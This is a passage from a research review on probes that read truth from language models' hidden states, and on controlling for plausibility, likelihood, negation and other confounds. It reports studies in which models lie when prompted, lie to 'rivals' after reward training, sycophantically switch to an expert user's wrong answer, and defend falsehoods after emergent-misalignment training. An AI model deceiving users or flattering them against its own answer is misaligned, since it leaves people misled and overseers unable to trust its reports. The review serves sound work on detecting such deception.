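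With a persona prompt, Llama 3.3 70B always identified itself as the character. False claims that the character would have believed lost slightly less of their truth probe score than the matched falsehoods did. This happened for all 15 characters, so the probe isn't completely independent of the persona, but the shift was too small to place the believed falsehoods among the truths.

The paper also trained the models in various ways and measured scores on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. Training Llama on 300 answers written in character raised the scores of falsehoods the character would have believed by only 0.05. When the user challenged these falsehoods, the model defended them 14% of the time, compared with 65% for truths the character would also have accepted. More intensive character training raised the falsehoods' scores by 0.12 and the rate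 of defence to 62%.

The largest change came in a model that was trained on bad medical advice and was not playing a character. Such training can make a model harmful in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The model's truth signal rose by 0.28 for false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities, and the model defended 56% of the false claims in a wider set. Ordinary role-play therefore seems to change what a model says much more than what it represents as true, while some kinds of training change both.

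This seems to contradict the Marks/Bürger truth probe's poor score on personas (0.607), since the two probes learned from similar statements. The layer probably explains much of the difference. In *When Role-playing*, a probe trained on plain text dropped to chance on conversations at layers 24 to 30 of Llama, but reached an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56, the layer used for the paper's main results. Von Klinski and colleagues used layer 18 for the Marks/Bürger truth probe. That probe also scored only 0.766 when both answers followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so much of its poor performance is unrelated to personas.

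Claims that people once believed also partly test whether the probe responds to plausibility. After the training in character, they scored 0.43 on average, much higher than the simple falsehoods at 0. The paper's results under persona prompts don't support plausibility as the explanation, because there the matched falsehoods that nobody believed scored about the same as the once-believed claims. Both kinds probably score high because they differ from the simple statements that set the scale. The test is limited because a theory that was plausible in 1880 may not be plausible to a model trained on modern physics.

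### When the user expects a falsehood

Ying and colleagues tested probes on two kinds of lying in which the user's expectations matter. Probes trained on factual and other kinds of truth transferred well to most other datasets, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on each of these two kinds of lying.

For the first kind, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues count the true ones as lies. The usual definition wouldn't, because the model presumably believes them. The low score is therefore less of a failure than it looks. With the labels reversed, a probe that tracked only factual truth should score near 0, and one that tracked only compliance with the prompt near 1. A score of 0.55 is what one would expect if the probe gave the two about equal weight, so that they cancelled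 out. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, so it had partly learned to flag true statements.

The second kind is sycophantic lying, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B multiple-choice science questions without any context. They then asked again as a user who claimed to be an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, and named an answer. The model switched to the user's answer on 8.5% of questions. They paired each switch with a prompt that had the same biography and question, but in which the user named the model's original answer and the model kept it.

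This design removes several cues at once, because in both members of a pair the model agrees with the user and gives the answer it chose itself. A probe that relied on likelihood or on agreement with the user should therefore score near chance. The probes also seem to have missed factual truth here. When Ying and colleagues kept only questions the model had first answered correctly, so that every switch was to a wrong answer, the results were almost the same.

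It is less certain that these answers are lies. A prompt saying that a physics professor disagrees may give the model good reason to change its belief, and the new answer would then be sincere. The model switched more often both when it had been less confident and when its first answer was wrong, as a reasonable person might. If so, the prompt would have changed the model's belief, which is the problem Smith and colleagues describe.

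Ying and colleagues also trained a probe on all the datasets together, including both of these, and it did well on every one. The hidden states must therefore contain something that distinguishes giving in to the user from agreeing all along, although a sincere change of mind could look similar. They explain the results with a "truthfulness spectrum", in which some directions in a model track truth in nearly every domain, some in only one, and others in between. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these directions, so it may fail elsewhere even though a more general direction exists.

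The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant seems to make sycophancy harder to detect. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of the 8B and 70B Llama models, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the assistant versions. In the Qwen models, the directions for sycophancy and for other kinds of truth also became less similar after this training, but only when the probes used stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a probe fits its training data.

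## How can a probe be built and tested so that plausibility cannot stand in for truth?

If every true statement in the training data is plausible and every false one is implausible, no training method or amount of similar data can make a probe track truth rather than plausibility. Researchers need statements that are plausible but false, or implausible but true, both to train the probe and to test it.

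### When two labels are identical

Let $y_i$ be 1 if training statement $i$ is true and 0 if it is false, and let $c_i$ be 1 if it is plausible and 0 if it isn't. If $y_i = c_i$ for every statement, the logistic regression loss is the same for both sets of labels:

$$L(w, b;\, y) = L(w, b;\, c) \quad \text{for every } w \text{ and } b$$

If the truth and plausibility labels match on every training example, training a truth probe and training a plausibility probe produce the same probe. The same is true of mass-mean probes and neural networks, because they too learn only from hidden states and labels. The resulting probe might happen to track truth, but held-out data of the same kind can't show whether it does.

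Jayabahu calls this situation perfect aliasing and demonstrated it with a game. Each prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite, so the prescribed answer always matches the true bit for allies and never does for rivals. The model replies in a two-letter code that changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter comes next.

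For a probe trained only on allies, "true bit" and "prescribed answer" are two names for the same labels. On rivals the labels are opposites, so the probe's two scores must satisfy

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true bit}} + \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1$$

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time. The ally-trained probe then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rivals. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the ally-trained probe's low score does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth.

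That second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. The probe may also have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, a probe trained on both groups stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. However, this model lied to rivals much less consistently.

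When two properties have identical training labels, a probe may follow either one. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, but probes trained on allies still followed the true bit, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. In Llama 3.1 8B, two probes that were perfect on allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. Jayabahu trained the lower-scoring probe on the prompt being tested and the other on a different prompt. A comparison between prompts should therefore include a single probe with fixed weights, because a change in the probe can otherwise look like a change in the model.

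### Building the four cells

Plausibility needs a measure that doesn't come from the probe or the model. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) used a five-point scale with the labels "impossible", "technically possible", "plausible", "likely" and "very likely". It reused existing ratings of answers shown without arguments and collected five new ratings per answer in each of three conditions with arguments. Arguments written by language models swayed people's ratings, so raters should see only the statement. They should also say whether they already knew the answer, because someone who knows that Canberra is Australia's capital will rate the claim that Sydney is the capital as impossible, and that rating measures knowledge of the fact.

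A model's own probabilities are a poor substitute for these ratings. *Event knowledge in large language models* compared plausible and implausible events with two living participants. The estimated effect of plausibility was 0.38 in people's ratings but averaged 0.07 in the models' scores. Word frequency also affected several models' scores but had no reliable effect on people's ratings.

Suppose researchers count statements with average ratings of 4 or more as plausible and those with 2 or less as implausible, and drop the rest. They then collect 100 each of plausible truths, implausible truths, plausible falsehoods and implausible falsehoods. The true and false statements must also have matching ratings within each plausibility level. If the plausible truths average 4.7 and the plausible falsehoods 4.1, a probe could still separate them by plausibility alone.

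The cells should also match in length, topic and likelihood under the model being tested. *Truth-value judgment in language models* describes earlier research in which truthfulness probes also correlated with sentence length and word frequency. Date comparisons like the one about Cleopatra make it easier to match words and length.

The probe should be trained on some topics and tested on others, and both sets should include true and false statements of both kinds, plausible and implausible. All versions of a statement must stay on the same side of the split. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that its earlier results were too high partly because examples from the same source item were split between training and test.

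### A worked example with 400 statements

Two hypothetical probes carry the same amount of information about truth. As before, $T$ is $+1$ for true and $-1$ for false, and $P$ is $+1$ for plausible and $-1$ for implausible. The truth-only probe scores each statement as $T + \varepsilon$ and the mixed probe scores it as $T + 1.5P + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When two groups differ by $d$ in average score, the AUROC for telling them apart is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$.

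An ordinary collection of 400 statements might have 180 plausible truths, 20 implausible truths, 20 plausible falsehoods and 180 implausible falsehoods. The balanced collection has 100 of each. Both contain 40,000 pairs of one true and one false statement, but the true statement is the more plausible one in far more of the ordinary collection's pairs.

| True statement against false statement | Ordinary set, pairs | Balanced set, pairs | Mixed probe, AUROC | Truth-only probe, AUROC |
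|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible against implausible | 32,400 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Both plausible | 3,600 | 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Both implausible | 3,600 | 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Implausible against plausible | 400 | 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| **All pairs, ordinary set** | 40,000 | | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| **All pairs, balanced set** | | 40,000 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

On the ordinary set, the mixed probe scores higher than the truth-only probe, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.92 and an accuracy of 93% compared with 84%. Anyone relying on those figures would choose the mixed probe, even though it labels 69% of plausible falsehoods true. This error shows up in the conflict cases, which make up only one pair in a hundred.

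Comparing statements of equal plausibility can't distinguish these two probes, since both have an AUROC of 0.92. It can rule out a probe that reads only plausibility, which would score 0.50. A report therefore needs both the AUROC within each level of plausibility and the AUROC on conflict cases alone. Cell size also matters because, for a probe near chance, the 95% margin of error on the conflict cases is about 0.18 with 20 statements per cell and 0.08 with 100.

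A similar test has worked for grammar. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes only on plausible sentences to separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones, then tested them on implausible sentences. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.06 percentage points, and by at most 4.34 points in any model. If the probes had been detecting odd meaning instead of bad grammar, accuracy should have fallen much more. So probes can detect at least one property of sentences almost as well when plausibility changes.

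### Baselines that see only the text

A text-only baseline is a classifier that receives the words of a statement but no hidden states. If it matches the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the hidden states contribute anything. The comparison is fair only if both classifiers are tested the same way. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) used a baseline built on short sequences of words and characters. This baseline had the same targets, data splits and calibration as the probe, but its regularisation was fixed in advance. According to the paper, a tie would have removed this evidence for reading the internal state.

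Comparing a probe with text-based classifiers is more informative when the wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B to identify what capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with deceptive surface cues, the probes were 79% accurate, while classifiers based on word sequences or sentence embeddings reached about 62%. The hidden states therefore contained information that these classifiers did not capture.

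Beating a baseline rules out only the cues that the baseline can detect. A baseline that uses word counts detects plausibility poorly, so a probe could easily beat it by reading plausibility. A second language model that reads the statement is a much stronger baseline, but it may determine whether the statement is true, so matching the probe's accuracy wouldn't show that the probe relies on plausibility.

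In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) compared probes on five models with a baseline that used only word counts. On the SelfAware benchmark, the probes separated answerable from unanswerable questions with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99, but the two kinds of question came from different sources, and word counts alone reached 0.87. On CREPE, a set of real Reddit questions, some of which rest on a false assumption, the AUROC fell to 0.59 for word counts and to between 0.69 and 0.73 for the probes.

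Subtracting the effect of the words would have greatly overestimated the probe's score on the natural questions. If word counts and the probe's other cues were independent, as in the earlier calculation for premises, a probe scoring 0.98 would still score about 0.96 from the other cues alone. Part of the drop to about 0.7 on the natural questions may reflect a harder task, since spotting a false assumption differs from recognising an unanswerable philosophical question. Still, the drop suggests that the original questions contained clues that word counts had missed.

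Dates can cause the same problem. Researchers sometimes test whether a probe can predict a model's errors by mixing easy questions with questions about events after the model's training cutoff. Kazei (2026) points out in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* that the questions the model answers correctly are then nearly the same as the questions from before the cutoff, so a correctness probe can succeed just by detecting dates, such as a mention of 2025.

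Kazei added the missing category, obscure questions about events before the cutoff, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars. The small model Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62% of the well-known older questions, 33% of the obscure older ones and 19.5% of those about events after the cutoff. Simple features of the text were enough to tell whether a question fell before or after the cutoff with about 95% accuracy.

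The correctness probe beat the strongest text baseline by 2.4 percentage points on all the questions and by 3.0 points on the older ones, but did 2.5 points worse on the obscure ones. All three differences were within the variation between test runs. That baseline was hard to beat because its input also included which of the three categories each question belonged to. The result doesn't hold for every model. On two other sets of trivia questions, a probe on Llama 3.2 3B beat the text baselines by 21 to 25 points.

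When a prompt supplies the facts, removing them gives another baseline, as it did for the small Qwen model that always answered YES. This control can't identify which clues remain in the conclusion, and it has no equivalent for facts stored in a model's weights.

### Removing likelihood by regression

Researchers who can't match their statements for likelihood can try to remove its effect afterwards. For each number $h_j$ in the hidden state, they fit a straight line that predicts it from the statement's log-probability $\ell$, then subtract the prediction:

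$$\tilde{h}_j = h_j - (a_j + b_j\,\ell)$$

Researchers can remove the effect of a confounding variable and then train the probe on what remains. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used this method to remove the effect of prompt length. In predicting whether a model's program would pass its tests, prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.881 for the uncorrected probe.

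Fitting $a_j$ and $b_j$ on all the data would let information from the test set into training. *Family lexicon*, a brain-imaging study that controlled for the length of people's names, fitted the lines on each training set and applied them unchanged to the test set. Another brain-imaging study, *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, compared regression with balancing the groups. It also checked whether the data still predicted the confound and whether the confound still predicted the outcome. Both checks would be useful for truth probes.

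Regressing out log-probability can also remove the truth signal. If truth and log-probability have a correlation of $r$, only a share $1 - r^2$ of the variation in truth is independent of log-probability. That share is 28% for Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities and 10% for their statements about Spanish translations. A probe that fails after this correction may have lost most of the signal it was meant to find. If the correlation were 1, no variation would remain, so regression can't separate truth from a confound that matches it perfectly.

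A straight-line correction can also leave in place any curved relationship with likelihood, and removing likelihood doesn't remove plausibility. The correction may not transfer to new data either. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) found that more probable answers were usually correct more often, but the relationship was negative on IFEval, a test of following instructions. A line fitted where likely answers tend to be right could therefore distort the scores where they tend to be wrong.

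### What negated pairs can separate

Negated pairs were an early attempt to fill missing cells. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, used them to explain why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. Their account is roughly that

$$h \approx \mu + T\,g + T N\,q$$

where $N$ is $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The vector $g$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while the contribution of $q$ reverses under negation.

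If all the training statements are affirmative, $N$ is always 1 and only the sum $g + q$ is visible. This is perfect aliasing again. A mass-mean probe would learn that sum, and on negated statements the average score of the true ones minus that of the false ones would be proportional to

$$(g + q)\cdot(g - q) = \|g\|^2 - \|q\|^2$$

The probe therefore ranks negated statements backwards wherever $q$ is longer than $g$. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explained in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, $q$ explained about 38% and $g$ about 9%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers $g$ dominated. This fits the finding that probes trained on affirmative city statements ranked negated ones backwards in the early layers and recovered in later ones.

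In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues estimated $g$ and $q$ together from affirmative and negated statements and used them to build a detector that was 94% accurate on simple statements. According to the paper's forum summary, the detector was 95% accurate on more realistic lies, compared with 79% for logistic regression. However, according to the same discussion, $g$ could still be a combination of other features.

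*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) prefers this kind of direction to logistic regression for a related reason. Its logistic regression probes had at least 98% training accuracy at every regularisation strength, but the features they relied on changed with the strength. High accuracy therefore doesn't show what a probe measures, even when the data and method stay the same.

As the earlier Paris examples showed, negated pairs can separate truth from likelihood but not from plausibility. The same approach could work with plausibility in place of negation:

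$$h \approx \mu + T\,g + P\,p + T P\,k$$

If a dataset contains only plausible truths and implausible falsehoods, $T$ and $P$ are always equal, so we can estimate only the sum $g + p$. Estimating all the terms requires all four combinations of truth and plausibility.

### Confounds that remain

Balancing plausibility does not remove other confounds. Passing a list of confound tests rules out only the properties on that list. Von Klinski and colleagues showed this when they tested the Did-You-Lie probe in Gemma 4 and it failed under a shared persona.

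Crossing truth with every suspected confound quickly multiplies the number of cells in the design. With $k$ yes-or-no confounds, a complete design has $2^{k+1}$ cells. Three confounds, such as plausibility, likelihood and negation, give 16 cells, so 400 statements would leave only 25 in each. Researchers can cross the confounds they consider most serious and match the rest on average, but they can't match confounds that nobody has identified.

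Filling the cells can create new confounds. If the implausible truths come from trivia books and the plausible falsehoods from lists of misconceptions, both may read like trick questions. A flexible classifier could then learn that a plausible claim in a trick-question style is false and an implausible one is true. A linear probe can't apply that rule by adding plausibility and style, but it could if the hidden state already encoded their combination. Using the same templates for the statements in all four cells makes this confound less likely.

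Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question controls for topic and difficulty. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe on the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning had an AUROC of 0.758 across questions, but it may have been detecting question difficulty rather than correctness. When one attempt at a question was right and another was wrong, a probe still scored the right one higher 74% of the time. However, this test used only 73 pairs, and the right attempts may also have been more plausible.

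### When the model itself is wrong

A probe can't recover facts that the model lacks, even on a perfectly balanced test. Suppose a model represents 30 of the 100 plausible falsehoods as true, and a probe reads that representation without error. The probe will label those 30 true, which looks exactly like a bias towards plausibility. Researchers therefore need to ask the model about each fact separately, in several wordings, and report the statements it gets wrong as a separate group.

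von Klinski and colleagues discarded questions that the ordinary assistant answered incorrectly. That is sensible for a lie detector, because it ensures that a false answer contradicts what the model otherwise says. But it also removes the cases in which a probe that follows belief and a probe that follows fact would disagree, so a high score on the remaining questions says little about how well the probe would catch honest mistakes.

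Researchers can deliberately train a model to make such mistakes. After Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents asserting false facts, standard truth probes often classified those facts as true. The probes may have been reading the models correctly, and retraining them on balanced statements would not reveal which documents were fabricated. Someone has to check the claim against a source outside the model, such as an official record, a measurement or a calculation that doesn't rely on the model's memory. The labels for the four cells need the same check, because labeling a misconception as true would train the probe to classify it as true.
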